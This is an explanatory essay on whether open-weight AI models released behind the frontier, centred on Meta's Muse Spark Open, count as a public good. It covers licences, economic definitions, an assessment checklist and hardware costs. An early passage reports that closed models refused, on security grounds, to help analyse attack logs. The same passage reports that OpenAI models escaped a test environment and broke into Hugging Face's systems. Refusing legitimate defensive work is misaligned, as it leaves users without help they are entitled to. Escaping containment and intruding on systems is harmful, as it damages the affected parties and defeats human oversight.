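# Judging whether open AI models released behind the frontier are a public good

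## What it means to release open models behind the frontier

Some AI companies let anyone download a capable model but keep their strongest model on their own servers. People disagree about whether the public gains something lasting from this arrangement. Meta gave a clear example within one week in October 2026.

On 12 October Meta launched Muse Wonder and Muse Wonder Full. Meta called them its most capable models and offered them only through its own services, a paid API for other companies' software and a coding tool named Muse Code (*Muse Wonder*, 2026). Alexandr Wang, who heads Meta's AI laboratory, described them as "true frontier models", meaning they were among the most capable at the time. Meta would not say whether it would ever let outsiders download them (Fried, *Meta unveils new frontier-class AI models to compete with OpenAI, Anthropic*, 2026).

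Three days later, on 15 October, Meta published a weaker model, Muse Spark Open, for anyone to download. Meta built it by giving extra safety training to Muse Spark 1.2, which it had offered as a closed service since August (Riley, 2026, *Meta releases 816B-parameter Muse Spark Open for coding and agent work*). By then Meta already had a newer version, 1.3, and a stronger model, Wonder. Wang explained the choice by saying that Meta generally does not open its most advanced technology, for reasons of security and performance (Kitson, 2026, *Meta expands its AI offering with open weight model Muse Spark Open*). An open-behind-the-frontier release is one like this, in which a developer publishes a weaker or older model and keeps its strongest one closed.

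### What weights are and what downloading them allows

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns them into numbers. It combines those numbers with a very large set of stored numbers, called weights, to calculate a probability for each possible next token. The weights are arbitrary before training. A training algorithm then repeatedly compares the model's predictions with real text and adjusts each weight a little to reduce the error, until the predictions are good. Scientific American's *China's open AI strategy is changing the race* compares the weights to billions or trillions of numerical dials. Because the weights hold most of what the model has learned, anyone with a copy of them and some standard software has a working copy of the model.

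That copy can be large. Muse Spark Open has 816 billion weights and uses 42 billion of them for any one token. At one byte per weight, the file takes up 816 gigabytes, far more than an ordinary laptop's memory. Meta reported running it on two linked Apple desktop computers with up to 512 gigabytes of memory each (*Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date*, 2026). People without such machines can pay a hosting company, such as Together AI or Fireworks AI, to run the model. They then depend on a host, but they can choose among several and don't have to use Meta.

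People who run a model's weights on their own hardware need not send their data to the developer. They can also study the model's internal workings, change it, and keep the same version for as long as they like. Users of a closed model, which outsiders can reach only through its owner's service or not at all, have none of these assurances. In June 2026 the Trump administration effectively forced two models by the AI company Anthropic off the market on security grounds, according to *Top AI companies say they want Chinese models to stay available* (Forlini, 2026). A closed service can also refuse legitimate requests. After OpenAI's models escaped a test environment in July 2026 and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which runs the main website for sharing models, the company tried to analyse the attack logs with commercial closed models. Those models refused on security grounds, so the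 company used open models that it could run itself, according to *Big Tech lines up in support of open-weight AI* (Axios, 2026).

The permanence of a download is also a drawback, because a developer who finds a dangerous flaw in a published model cannot recall or correct the copies. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has argued for this reason that open models become harder to control as they grow more capable.

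Muse Spark Open is an open-weight model, meaning that anyone can download its weights, even though its licence restricts some uses. Those restrictions keep it from being open source. An open-source developer lets people use and share the model freely, and also publishes the code and the information about training data that outsiders need to study and modify it. Researchers and standards groups still disagree about how much of the training process a developer must disclose. With the weights alone, outsiders can test how a model behaves but cannot check what went into it or rebuild it from scratch. James Landay, a computer scientist at Stanford University, told Scientific American that people often confuse the two categories, and that organisations should be cautious about models whose origins they cannot fully examine. Companies and journalists often say "open source" when they mean open weights,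 as Wang did when he told Fried that Meta was "still committed to open source".

Once people have the weights, they can make new models from them, most commonly by fine-tuning, which means training an existing model further for a particular use. A developer collects examples of the desired behaviour, such as well-written insurance letters, and trains the model on them, which changes the weights slightly. This costs far less than training a model from nothing. On the day of the release, Meta's engineers announced in PyTorch's *Muse Spark 1.2 Is Now Open Weights* (2026) that TorchTitan, a free training tool, already supported fine-tuning of Muse Spark Open. Meta's own safety training was also further training of this kind, so users can try to weaken it by fine-tuning the model toward the opposite behaviour.

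Distillation means training one model on the outputs of another. A developer puts many questions to a strong model, stores the answers, and trains a second model to give similar ones. Because this requires only the answers, a developer can distil a closed model through its ordinary paid service, with or without the owner's consent. Lichtenberg (2026) reported in *Jensen Huang just used his first ever X post* that the White House adviser Michael Kratsios had accused the Chinese company Moonshot AI of building its Kimi K3 model partly by distilling an American one.

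A derivative is a model made from another by further training, compression or merging. Compression makes a model smaller, for example by storing each weight less precisely, and merging combines the weights of several models into one. Companies also make derivatives of their own models. For example, Kitson described Muse Glimmer, a model with 30 billion weights that Meta published in August 2026, as derived from Muse Spark. Outsiders can make derivatives of derivatives, so a release can affect people well beyond those who downloaded the original model.

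### How the practice spread

Meta helped to popularise open-weight language models when it released Llama in 2023. Google followed in 2024 with Gemma, a family of small open-weight models released alongside its closed Gemini models. In August 2025 OpenAI released two gpt-oss models, its first open-weight language models since GPT-2 in 2019. Google and OpenAI offer their most capable models only through services they control. Meta came to do the same after launching the first Muse Spark as a closed model in April 2026. The Next Web, in *Meta's Muse Spark is here* (2026), called that launch a break from Meta's Llama heritage.

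Several Chinese laboratories publish models much nearer the top of their own range. DeepSeek drew wide attention to this approach with R1 in early 2025. Moonshot went further with Kimi K3, a 2.8-trillion-weight model introduced in July 2026. Demand was so heavy that the company stopped accepting new subscribers after three days, yet it still planned to publish the model's full weights by 27 July. In Moonshot's own tests, K3 generally performed better than OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and worse than Anthropic's Claude Fable 5. Kyle Chan, who studies China's technology policy at the Brookings Institution, told Scientific American that American export controls on advanced chips make open weights more attractive to such companies. They lack the hardware to serve every customer, but others can run a published model on their own hardware.

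A model can be "behind the frontier" relative to other companies' models or to its own developer's best model. Kimi K3 trailed the best American model, but Moonshot was publishing the same system it was selling. Muse Spark Open trails both Meta's own best model, Wonder, and the best open-weight models from China. In *Meta shakes up the frontiers, open and closed* (2026), Nathan Lambert, who follows open models closely, ranked Wonder behind only Anthropic's Opus 5.5 on traditional benchmarks (standard sets of test tasks) and roughly level with the leading models of OpenAI and Google. Lambert ranked Muse Spark Open behind Kimi K3 and GLM 5.3, a model by the Chinese company Z.ai.

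The second gap varies with the task. In Meta's published results, Muse Spark Open scored 76.4 on the coding test Terminal-Bench 2.1, compared with 85 for Kimi K3. On MCP-Atlas, which tests choosing and using software tools, it scored 89.2, higher than every rival Meta listed, including the Chinese models. Developers who wanted a strong open-weight model in October 2026 already had other options, but Meta added a strong American one. Lambert estimated that, without it and another new American model, more than twenty Chinese open-weight models would have outranked the best Western one. He also observed that Western open models attract far more users than Chinese models of similar size and performance, so the country of origin evidently matters to many users.

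### The July 2026 open letter

The fullest recent case for open weights came from industry. After the launch of Kimi K3, officials in Washington debated whether to restrict Chinese open-weight models. On 24 July 2026, 25 companies and organisations published *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), an open letter against such restrictions.

The letter first argues that open weights widen access, because startups, universities and public institutions can build on an advanced model without training one themselves or "paying frontier-model prices for every task". The signatories expect organisations to use the strongest systems for the hardest problems and cheaper, specialised ones for everything else. This argument fits releases like Meta's better than the rest of the letter does, because if most work does not need a frontier model, a model some way behind can do most of it.

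The argument from competition is that open weights let many organisations adapt and sell advanced models, so cloud providers, chip makers and application companies face more competition, as do model developers. This lowers prices and prevents a few companies from taking most of the gains. The third argument is that open weights give customers more control over what they buy. A company that builds its business on an open-weight model keeps its data to itself, can move the model to another host, and does not lose its work if a supplier changes its plans.

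The signatories conceded that developers can't control weights once they are released, and that modified versions are hard to trace or reverse. They gave no figures for the benefits, and their arguments don't all apply equally well to a company that withholds its best model. The argument about customer control applies to any downloaded model, strong or weak, but the argument about competition applies only in part. An open model behind the frontier can push down the price of routine work, but it gives no alternative to customers whose tasks only the strongest systems can do. The signatories also warned that reliance on a small number of closed models "leaves critical technology in the hands of a few providers", and some of the companies that signed the letter are among those providers.

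The first 25 signatories of *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* included Meta, Microsoft, Nvidia, IBM, Palantir, Hugging Face and the French AI company Mistral. They also included the investment firms Andreessen Horowitz and Y Combinator, and two non-profits, Mozilla and the Linux Foundation. None of the 25 was a university, school or hospital, although the letter names all three as beneficiaries. Google and OpenAI signed over the following weekend. *Open letters about AI development* (Willison, 2026) reports 235 signatories by 2 August, and Microsoft's later copy of the letter also lists Amazon, the chip makers AMD and Intel, and SpaceX.

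Many of these companies stand to earn money from open models. Nvidia sells the chips that run them, so each additional model in use can add to its sales. Amazon, Google and Microsoft rent out computing power, and all three offered Muse Spark Open on their cloud platforms from the day of its release. Replit, one of the first signatories, sells a programming service that runs on other companies' models. Its president, Michele Catasta, told Forlini that Chinese models could "apply some price pressure", which Catasta would welcome. OpenAI's motive is less obvious, since it earns most of its revenue from closed models. Forlini suggested that it may fear government control over which models a company can offer.

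Anthropic did not sign the letter. Amodei replied three days later that Anthropic opposed a ban on open-weight models, but he doubted that broad access to them helps defenders against cyberattacks more than it helps attackers. Anthropic also has a commercial interest, since it sells closed models and was preparing to go public, and Axios noted that plentiful open models could reduce its profits. The interests on both sides are a reason to look for evidence beyond the companies' own statements. They don't settle whether open models are a public good, because a chip maker can profit from a model that also greatly benefits a university.

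Critics of releasing open models behind the frontier object that a company that publishes its second-best model gives up little of its power, because it keeps its best one. Although the release looks public, they argue, a few firms still decide who may use the most capable systems, at what price and for what purposes. How can an outsider tell whether such a release gives the public a lasting good or only appears to?

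## Deciding what would count as a public good

People in this dispute use "public good" in at least two senses. Economists apply it to anything with two technical properties, no matter who supplies it or why. Campaigners for "public AI" mean systems built for the public's benefit by people who are accountable to the public. A company can meet the economists' definition by publishing a file and still do little of what the campaigners want.

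### The economists' definition

The economist Paul Samuelson set out the basic idea in 1954, describing a good of which each person's consumption "leads to no subtractions from any other individual's consumption of that good" (quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Public Goods*). Economists now call this property non-rivalry. If Bob eats a grain of rice, Sally cannot eat it, but both can listen to the same symphony.

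Samuelson put the difference in symbols a year later, in a passage that Knowledge Ecology International's *Social Goods* reprints. Suppose X is the total amount of a good, and two people consume x₁ and x₂ of it. For bread, x₁ + x₂ = X, so more for one person means less for the other. For a public good, x₁ = X and x₂ = X, because each person can enjoy all of it.

Another economist, Richard Musgrave, added the second property. A good is non-excludable if nobody can practicably keep people from using it. A homeowner who pays for a streetlight, for example, cannot stop the neighbours from benefiting. Most textbooks credit Samuelson with the whole definition, but Desmarais-Tremblay, in *Musgrave, Samuelson, and the crystallization of the standard rationale for public goods*, traces the version with both properties to Musgrave's work of 1969. The usual two-by-two table first appeared in a textbook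 that Musgrave co-wrote in 1973. Here it is with the parts of an AI service added to the standard examples:

| | Rivalrous | Non-rivalrous |
|---|---|---|
| **Excludable** | Private goods: food, clothes, computing power | Club goods: cinemas, unpublished weights, a closed model with capacity to spare |
| **Non-excludable** | Common-pool goods: fish stocks | Public goods: national defence, published weights |

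Published weights fit the definition of a public good well. Any number of people can download and run copies without leaving less for others, and exclusion soon becomes impractical because anyone who has a copy can pass it on. Before publication, the developer can easily exclude people because the file sits on its own servers. Publication therefore turns that one file from a club good into a public good. The developer's next model starts out excludable, and the developer decides separately whether to publish it.

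Computing power is a private good, because capacity used for one person's request is unavailable for anyone else's, and the owner of the chips can turn customers away. Access to a closed model is harder to classify. The model's weights are non-rivalrous, but every answer uses some computing power. While the owner has spare capacity, a new subscriber takes nothing from the others, as in a cinema with empty seats. When capacity runs short, the service becomes rivalrous, which is why Moonshot had to stop accepting new subscribers to Kimi K3. The owner can exclude people in either case.

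A restrictive licence makes published weights less purely a public good. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that excludability depends on law as well as technology. A determined person can climb any fence, so a field is private mostly because its owner has the right to remove trespassers and the courts will enforce it. Similarly, a developer can find and sue a large company that breaks a model's licence, but is unlikely to manage this with an anonymous user at home. The weights are then excludable for some people and not for others, which economists call a partial public good. Mancur Olson's example was a parade, which people in the buildings above watch for free while others buy tickets for the stands.

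The price of hardware is a different kind of barrier. The philosopher Angela Kallhoff allows a public good to have barriers to entry, as long as they aren't combined with a list of intended beneficiaries that excludes everyone else. Only people with boats benefit from a lighthouse, but there is no list of permitted boats. By this definition, published weights can be a public good even if running them takes an expensive computer, but a licence that bars particular groups would count against them. Samuelson called the pure public good an extreme case and thought economists could treat many real ones as blends of public and private goods, so a model that falls short of the pure case in a few ways could still qualify.

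### Amodei's statement

Dario Amodei called open-weight models without dangerous capabilities "a public good" in a statement that Anthropic published on 27 July 2026 in reply to the industry's open letter. He reasoned that they cost nothing "besides the compute needed to run them" and are valuable to businesses, developers and researchers.

By the economists' definition the conclusion is roughly right, but these reasons don't establish it. A free good can still be used up, as a sandwich is when someone eats it, and most things in a shop are valuable to somebody without being public goods. The remark about computing costs does suggest non-rivalry, since it implies that one more user costs the developer nothing. The case for non-excludability rests on the permanence of a release, which Amodei treats as a danger but which also helps make the file a public good.

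The economists' definition does not include the condition about dangerous capabilities. A model that could help someone make a biological weapon would be just as easy to copy and as hard to keep from people as a safe one. Its harms would also spread to people who never chose to use it, which would make it a public bad. Amodei is adding a judgement that the benefits of some models outweigh their harms. This is sensible, but his description may not cover the strongest open models for long. Astral Codex Ten's *Open Questions On Open Weights*, a blog post from August 2026, called the statement ambiguous and reported that the industry expected open-weight models to have dangerous hacking capabilities within a year. Amodei wants mandatory testing to determine which models are dangerous.

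Four days after Amodei's statement, another AI company, Thinking Machines Lab, used the same phrase in a different sense. Its *A Safe Path to Open Weights* (2026) calls safe open-weight models public goods on the grounds that they put AI development in many hands and let outsiders inspect the choices that went into training. These claims are about who has power over AI, and one could accept or reject them without considering rivalry or excludability.

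The economists' definition implies that markets will supply too few public goods. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of Sally and Bob, who each value a radio station at 100, when it costs 150. If they share the cost equally, each gains 25. If Sally pays the full cost, she loses 50, while Bob listens for free and gains 100. Each does better by not paying, whatever the other does, so nobody builds the station.

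A company that trains a model and publishes the weights is in Sally's position, because it bears the whole cost and can't stop others from using the result without paying. *Anthropic Says It's Against A Ban On Open Weight Models* (Masnick, 2026) points out that Amodei's company had not released any open-weight models at the time of his statement. A profit-seeking company that does publish one presumably expects some other return, and it will probably keep publishing only while that return lasts.

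### What advocates of public AI want

Advocates of public AI want more than files that anyone can copy. The Mozilla Foundation's *Public AI* calls for "public goods, public orientation, and public use". According to The Decoder, a technology news site, public goods here means open resources of every kind, from computing power and data to finished models. Public orientation means attending to people the market overlooks, and public use means prioritizing applications in the public interest. Mozilla argues that companies left to the market will build a narrow range of profitable products and neglect others, such as tools for detecting illegal mines. Publishing a model makes such a tool cheaper to build, but someone still has to pay to build it.

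A separate white paper with the same title, *Public AI* (2024), adds that the public should have ultimate control over development, and that any public goods a project produces should be maintained permanently so that people can safely build on them. An essay from the AI Now Institute, a research group that studies the power of technology companies, warns that openness can become a "fake veneer of positivity" for further consolidation. It argues that affected communities should help decide which problems AI projects tackle, and that the law should enforce accountability, with audits and impact assessments.

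The most exact version of these demands is the Digital Public Goods Standard, a list of nine requirements for software, data, content and AI systems. It belongs to the Digital Public Goods Alliance, which Norway, Sierra Leone, UNICEF and an Indian think tank founded in 2019. Besides meeting requirements for openness, such as having an approved open licence, a product must help to advance the United Nations' development goals, comply with privacy law and be designed to avoid harm. According to *AI systems as digital public goods* (Mirón Torres, 2025), the developer of an AI system must also publish all the data used to train and test it, along with the code and weights. An open-weight model released without its training data therefore does not meet the standard, however permissive its licence.

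In July 2026 the Digital Public Goods Alliance's *DPG Registry* listed only three AI systems among its 243 entries, each approved for a year at a time. Two of the Alliance's staff, Gimpel and Mirón Torres (2026), concede in *Navigating Alignment in AI Systems as DPGs* that some useful systems trained on sensitive data can't qualify, but argue that a lower threshold would erode the purpose of the Standard. In the United Nations University study *AI Systems as Digital Public Goods*, Stinckwich, Wong and colleagues (2026) would rather describe degrees of openness on a shared scale and allow controlled access to sensitive data.

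Even the Digital Public Goods Standard does not guarantee users a say. The Alliance and UNICEF convened a group of experts to adapt it to AI. In its discussion paper, the group treated participation and continuous feedback from users as part of responsible AI, but its final recommendations did not require them. Stinckwich and colleagues count this omission among the clearest gaps.

### The file and the arrangement

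In the foreword to the United Nations University study, the university's rector, Tshilidzi Marwala, writes that "open" describes a system's licence, while "public good" describes whom the system benefits. An economist would not accept this, because economists define a public good as non-rivalrous and non-excludable, and a good can be both even if hardly anyone benefits from it. The disagreement is partly verbal, but whether the released file is a public good is also a separate question from whether the arrangement that produces it serves the public interest. That arrangement includes who pays for the models, who decides which ones to publish, and whom those people answer to. Supporters and critics of a release can both be right, because supporters tend to point to the file, which anyone can copy, and critics to the company, which alone decides what it will publish next.

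Suppose a company publishes a model with no restrictions on its use, keeps a much stronger one for paying customers, and can stop publishing whenever it likes. The published weights are a public good, but the company lacks a public-interest structure, meaning rules, funding and accountability that bind it to serve the public even when that is against its own interests. Now suppose a public health service trains a model on patients' records, gives patients' representatives a vote on its uses, and lets only accredited researchers run it. The weights are a club good, yet the arrangement may serve the public very well. Publishing them could harm patients, since models sometimes memorise private material from their training data. A publicly funded open model, such as Switzerland's Apertus, could in principle be a public good and also have a public-interest structure.

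Some critics also argue that everyone should be able to use the most capable models. Musgrave used the term "merit goods" for goods, such as school lunches and healthcare, that a community considers too important to leave to the market, even though they may be rivalrous and excludable, as Desmarais-Tremblay explains. Critics who see frontier AI as a merit good need to show that access to it is important enough. Releasing a weaker model doesn't give everyone that access, but the weaker model could still be a public good.

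Supporters may object that it is unreasonable to examine the arrangement at all when a company is giving something away. Nobody was entitled to Muse Spark Open, and people who don't want it can ignore it. If critics answer every gift by demanding influence over the company's next model, companies may stop giving, which would be a loss because markets already supply too few public goods. The essay from the AI Now Institute gives this objection some support. Its demand for public participation applies to projects funded by governments and others, and it does not say that a company must hold a vote before giving away a model.

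The objection works as a defence of the release itself, since a company does not wrong anyone by publishing its second-best model without submitting to public control. It works less well once somebody proposes to rely on future releases. Someone who donates books to a town library owes the readers no say over future donations, but a town that plans to stop buying books because of the donations should find out whether they will continue. The same applies to a school system that builds its services on an open model, or a government that leaves access to AI to the market because companies have been publishing models, and the more they rely on these releases, the more they need to know about the arrangement behind them.

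### A checklist for both questions

Of the nine items in the checklist below, use rights and cost of use show how far the file is a public good in practice, and lag and measured gain show how much it is worth. The other five concern the arrangement.

| Item | Observations that count for | Observations that count against |
|---|---|---|
| Use rights | Anyone may use, change and share the model for any lawful purpose, and the developer cannot revoke the permission | The licence bars certain groups or competing products, or lets the developer change the terms later |
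| Cost of use | A school or small firm can afford to run the model, or can choose among several cheap hosts | Only large companies can afford to run it, or a single host controls the price |
| Lag | Independent tests on many kinds of task show a short gap that is steady or shrinking | The gap is growing, or looks short only on tests that the developer chose |
| Measured gain | Users do something better or more cheaply than they could with the best existing alternative | Many people download the model, but they already had one that was as good |
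| Return to the company | The company earns money in ways that leave users free to go elsewhere, and is open about them | The company profits mainly by drawing users into paid services that are hard to leave |
| Control | Outsiders can build competing models of similar strength, or have a formal say in who may use the strongest ones | A few companies alone decide who may use the strongest models, at what price and for what |
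| Reason for withholding | The company publishes evidence of a specific danger and states what would change its decision | The company mentions safety in general terms, or withholds models no more dangerous than those already open |
| Durability | Secure funding or a binding commitment would keep new models coming if the company's interests changed | The company can stop at any time, or has already stopped once when its strategy changed |
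| Accountability | Independent auditors can inspect the work, users can obtain a remedy, and someone can overrule the developer | The developer's own account is the only evidence, and nobody can overrule it |

The measured gain from a release depends on what would have happened without it. The OECD's *AI openness* recommends assessing both risks and benefits by comparing release with keeping the model closed and with other tools such as search engines. It also warns that the results depend on the baseline. If each risk assessment uses the previous release as its baseline, people can gradually come to tolerate a great deal of harm. Similarly, a twenty-first good open model may add almost no benefit, although it would have been very valuable had it come first.

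A return to the company does not by itself count against a release. A company cannot charge for copies of a public good, so if it gets nothing else back, it has little reason to publish again. A good return from selling computing power, for instance, makes the release less of a gift but makes future releases more likely. The return matters to users only if the company earns it by limiting their freedom to leave.

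Control can mean control over one's own copy of a model, which anyone who downloads it has, or control over the most capable systems. Astral Codex Ten observes that people with the weights can use a model but cannot become their own frontier laboratory. Evidence of the first kind of control therefore shouldn't count as evidence of the second.

Accountability is difficult to verify even where a formal standard exists. Stinckwich and colleagues note that expert recommendations for the Digital Public Goods Standard would require developers to submit more evidence about testing and risk, but would not set up an independent body to check it. An assessor should therefore give more weight to an audit the developer could not control than to a long set of documents the developer wrote.

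The best evidence about an arrangement is what the operator does when serving the public is against its own interests. While publishing a model is good for business, a company with no obligations may act exactly like an institution bound to serve the public. They differ when publishing stops being profitable, or when an audit would be embarrassing. Meta had no such obligation and stopped publishing its best work in April 2026.

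## Reading who may use the model and at what cost

An assessor can settle most of the checklist's first two items, use rights and cost of use, within days of a release by checking what the developer published, the licence, and how much memory the model needs. It makes sense to check them in that order, because a licence covers only what the developer has published, and permission to run a model is of little use to someone without a machine with enough memory for it.

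### What the developer published

Besides the weights, a release can contain code, data and documentation. Code may help people run the model faster or train it further, and the developer's original training code would help them rebuild it. Data, or a good description of it, shows what the model learned from. Documentation ranges from test results to advice on safe use. Developers often publish only some of this, so it helps to list each part and note what it allows people to do.

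The code that PyTorch announced alongside the weights of Muse Spark Open consists of fine-tuning support and kernels, which are small programs that speed up particular calculations on particular chips. Both help people who already have the weights, but neither documents how Meta trained the model. Meta reported that the kernels made individual calculations up to 3.95 times faster, but the only gain it reported for the whole model was 3%, on one AMD chip.

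Meta's announcement includes no training data. A technical write-up by Hugging Face, which Riley quotes, mentions "real developer workflows" such as long debugging sessions. Readers can learn from this what kind of work the model was trained on, but they can't check whether the training data included answers to the coding tests for which Meta reported scores.

On the day of release, Meta published a model card, a summary of the model's properties and test results, and promised a full evaluation report soon. An assessor should count a promised report as missing until it appears. According to Lambert, the model card also recommends running the model inside a larger system with additional safeguards. A large company can build those, but a small charity may have to buy them, which adds to the cost of use.

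### Whether the weights are enough

The Open Source Initiative, a non-profit that maintains the standard definition of open-source software, published a definition of open-source AI in October 2024. Under it, people must be free to use a system for any purpose without asking permission, to study how it works, to modify it, and to share it with or without changes. The developer must also supply what people need to exercise those freedoms:

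- the weights;
- the complete code used to train and run the system;
- enough information about the training data for a skilled person to build a substantially equivalent system.

The developer must explain where all the data came from, how it selected and processed the data, and where people can get any data that is public or for sale. It may withhold data that it cannot lawfully share, such as medical records. The Digital Public Goods Standard is stricter about data, because it requires the data itself.

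Some people think the weights alone are enough for most users. Someone who downloads a model usually wants to run it, perhaps after fine-tuning it on a few thousand examples, and needs only the weights and standard tools. A hospital that wants help with its letters would gain nothing from trillions of words of training text, and couldn't afford to train a model on them. The comparison with ordinary software partly supports this view, because a finished program is very hard to edit without its source code, whereas people can change a model's behaviour by training the weights directly. A strict requirement to publish training data might also lead to fewer releases, since publishing it helps a developer's competitors and invites copyright claims.

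The case for releasing training data is that some work can't be done with the weights alone. Researchers need to search the data to check whether a model has memorised a benchmark's questions, or to learn why it gives worse medical advice about women than about men. Outsiders also need the data and the training code to build a successor. The weights of Muse Spark Open will still run in 2036, but the model's knowledge will be ten years old, and fine-tuning can only partly update it.

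Far more people want to run a model than to study one, so the weights provide most of the immediate benefit. But people who only run the model also depend on those who study it. A hospital using the model will never search the training data, but it is safer if someone else can. An assessor should therefore rate a weights-only release as good for use and adaptation and poor for study and reproduction, and not average the two ratings into a single openness score.

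### What the licence allows

A model that anyone can download may still have restrictions on its use. Anyone can download Muse Spark Open, but some companies need Meta's agreement to sell access to it, and certain uses are prohibited for everyone.

The MIT and Apache 2.0 licences, which programmers have used for decades, make a good baseline. The MIT licence, only a few paragraphs long, lets anyone use, copy, change, share and sell a work if they keep the copyright notice and licence text with it. Apache 2.0 gives similar permissions, makes them irrevocable, and adds permission to use any of the contributors' patents that the work relies on. People who pass the work on must include the licence and mark the files they have changed. Anyone who sues claiming that the work infringes a patent loses the patent permission. Neither licence restricts what a model is used for, how large its user can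 be, or what people do with its answers.

Meta released Muse Glimmer, a much smaller model than Muse Spark Open, under Apache 2.0, as Hugging Face (2026) reported in August. Two months later, it wrote the new Muse Model License for Muse Spark Open. The terms of a company's open model are therefore not a reliable guide to the terms of its next one. Meta described the new terms as allowing "many developers to use the model for free", which implies that some developers can't.

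Moonshot took a middle course with Kimi K2, an earlier model than K3, releasing it under the MIT licence with one extra condition. Commercial products with more than 100 million monthly users, or more than $20 million in monthly revenue, must prominently display the model's name.

| | MIT and Apache 2.0 | Kimi K2's modified MIT | Muse Model License |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Barred uses** | None | None | Military and critical infrastructure uses, and anything else its acceptable-use policy rules out |
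| **Label on products** | None | Only on very large products | Required |
| **Separate agreement** | Never needed | Never needed | Needed above a revenue threshold |
| **Model's outputs** | No conditions | No conditions | The licence's conditions carry over |
| **Derivatives** | Keep the notices | Keep the notices, and the label on very large products | The licence's conditions carry over |

Published accounts of the revenue threshold differ. According to Riley, a company needs a separate agreement with Meta if it sells the model as a hosted service and had more than $20 million in gross revenue over twelve months. Lambert puts the threshold at $20 million a month across the company's entire business and does not limit it to hosts. A hosting company with $60 million in annual revenue would therefore need Meta's agreement under Riley's account but not under Lambert's. The required label also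 differs, with "Built with Muse Spark Open" in one account and "Built with Muse" in the other.

A company near the threshold should read the licence itself, which is posted with the weights on Hugging Face, rather than rely on a summary. The definitions are the best place to start, because "revenue" could mean revenue from the model, from the company or from its whole corporate group. The next things to check are the permissions, their conditions, and any clause that lets the developer change or end the licence.

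The acceptable-use policy, a list of things users agree not to do, matters mainly because it bans critical infrastructure uses. Governments usually include power, water and healthcare in that category, so the ban could affect public services more than ordinary businesses. A water company may well be barred from letting the model control its pumps, which seems a sensible precaution. Whether it could use the model to answer customers' letters would depend on how the policy defines critical infrastructure use. Even a reasonable list of prohibited uses conflicts with the Open Source Initiative's definition of open source.

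A ban on a use counts less heavily against calling the weights a public good than a ban on a group of people does, because everyone can still use the model for something else. Meta has imposed both. Its use policy for Llama 3.2, an earlier family of models, barred individuals and companies based in the European Union from using the versions that could process images. This restriction resembles Kallhoff's list of intended beneficiaries.

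The conditions on outputs can apply to people who never downloaded the model. Suppose a university uses Muse Spark Open to write 100,000 sample explanations of school mathematics and trains a small tutoring model on them. On Lambert's reading, Meta's conditions cover those explanations and any derivatives, so the tutoring model might have to carry Meta's label and follow its use policy. Lambert finds it legally unclear whether developers can safely train on the outputs at all. Meta's earlier *Llama 3.2 Community License Agreement* (2024) had a narrower rule, which required anyone who distributed a model trained on Llama's outputs to begin the model's name with "Llama". Some other companies set no such conditions. NVIDIA (2026), in its April open model agreement, allows people to create and distribute derivatives and claims no ownership of outputs.

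The Muse licence is nevertheless fairly mild for most users. Riley reports that developers pay no fee to adapt the model or include it in their own software, and Lambert notes that the licence permits internal research and applications. A school that runs the model for its own teachers probably owes Meta nothing. The terms are most burdensome for hosting companies, developers who train other models, and anyone whose work might count as critical infrastructure.

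### Terms that few people obey

Many users may ignore the licence terms. Meta also required a label on products built with Llama, and Lambert says that almost nobody complied. He expects Meta to pursue only egregious violations of the new licence, and describes its terms as "unproven in court". He also says that licences have not so far determined which models people adopt. An assessor can largely ignore the terms for a hobbyist at home, but not for every user.

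An unenforced licence restriction most affects organisations that obey the rules, including the institutions that public-good arguments usually mention. Universities, hospitals and government departments have lawyers and purchasing rules, and many would reject a model whose terms they expected to break. A start-up can ignore the restriction for years, until a larger company offers to buy it and checks its licences.

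The developer can also start enforcing its terms at any time. Under the Llama 3.2 licence, Meta could end the rights of anyone in breach, who then had to delete the model. A company that has built its main product on a model while ignoring the conditions is relying on the developer's goodwill, which may end if the developer changes strategy or finds that the company has become a competitor. An assessor should note how often a developer enforces its terms, but should judge use rights by the terms as written, since a user can rely only on those in a dispute.

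### How much memory the model needs

To run at a practical speed, a model's weights have to fit in a computer's working memory. The amount of memory they take up is the number of weights multiplied by the bytes used to store each one:

memory in gigabytes = billions of weights × bytes per weight

The number of bytes depends on the precision. Developers often store each weight in two bytes (16 bits). Users can round the weights to fit into one byte or less, which saves memory but loses some detail and can make the model's answers worse. For the 816 billion weights of Muse Spark Open, the results are as follows:

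| Precision | Memory for the weights | Do two 512 GB machines hold it? |
|---|---|---|
| Two bytes per weight | 816 × 2 = 1,632 GB | No, it takes four |
| One byte per weight | 816 × 1 = 816 GB | Yes, with 208 GB to spare |
| A 4-bit format | About 493 GB | Yes, with 531 GB to spare |

The 4-bit figure comes from Apple's *Local and Distributed Large LLM Inference with MLX and RDMA* (2026). Four bits are half a byte, so the weights themselves take up 408 GB. The format also stores one scaling number for each group of 16 weights, which adds half a bit per weight and brings the total to 459 GB. The rest of the reported figure is probably due to parts of the model that remain at higher precision.

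Meta ran the model on two linked Mac Studios, which are Apple desktop computers. They can hold only a compressed version, because the full model uses two bytes (16 bits) per weight. Apple's own speed tests used the 4-bit version. Users relying on a published benchmark score therefore need to know which precision produced it, since the version they can afford to run may do worse.

Besides its weights, a running model keeps intermediate results in memory, and these take up more space as the conversation or document gets longer. That is why even the 4-bit version won't run on a single 512 GB machine, although the weights alone would just fit.

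All 816 billion weights have to be in memory, because the model uses a different selection of them for each token. It uses only 42 billion for any one token, which makes it faster. Another easy mistake is to calculate the memory from those 42 billion, which at one byte each would take up only 42 GB and fit on a good desktop computer.

### Buying or renting

A Mac Studio with 512 GB of memory costs $22,299, according to *Apple reveals pricing for Mac Studio with 512GB of RAM* (Miller, 2026), published at the end of October. The pair that can run the compressed versions therefore costs $44,598, and the four needed to run the model at its native precision would cost $89,196. *512GB Mac Studio arrives with a jaw-dropping price* (Pandey, 2026) reports that two machines with 256 GB cost less than one with 512 GB, so four of the smaller machines would be a cheaper way to run the compressed versions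 with the same total memory.

Most of that price is for memory. Going from 96 GB to 512 GB adds $15,500, or about $37 per extra gigabyte. That is about 3.9 times the per-gigabyte cost of the same upgrade in 2025, according to TechRadar's *Apple will now sell you a Mac Studio with 512GB of RAM*. The cost of using an open model can therefore rise steeply while its licence and weights stay the same, so an assessment of that cost needs a date.

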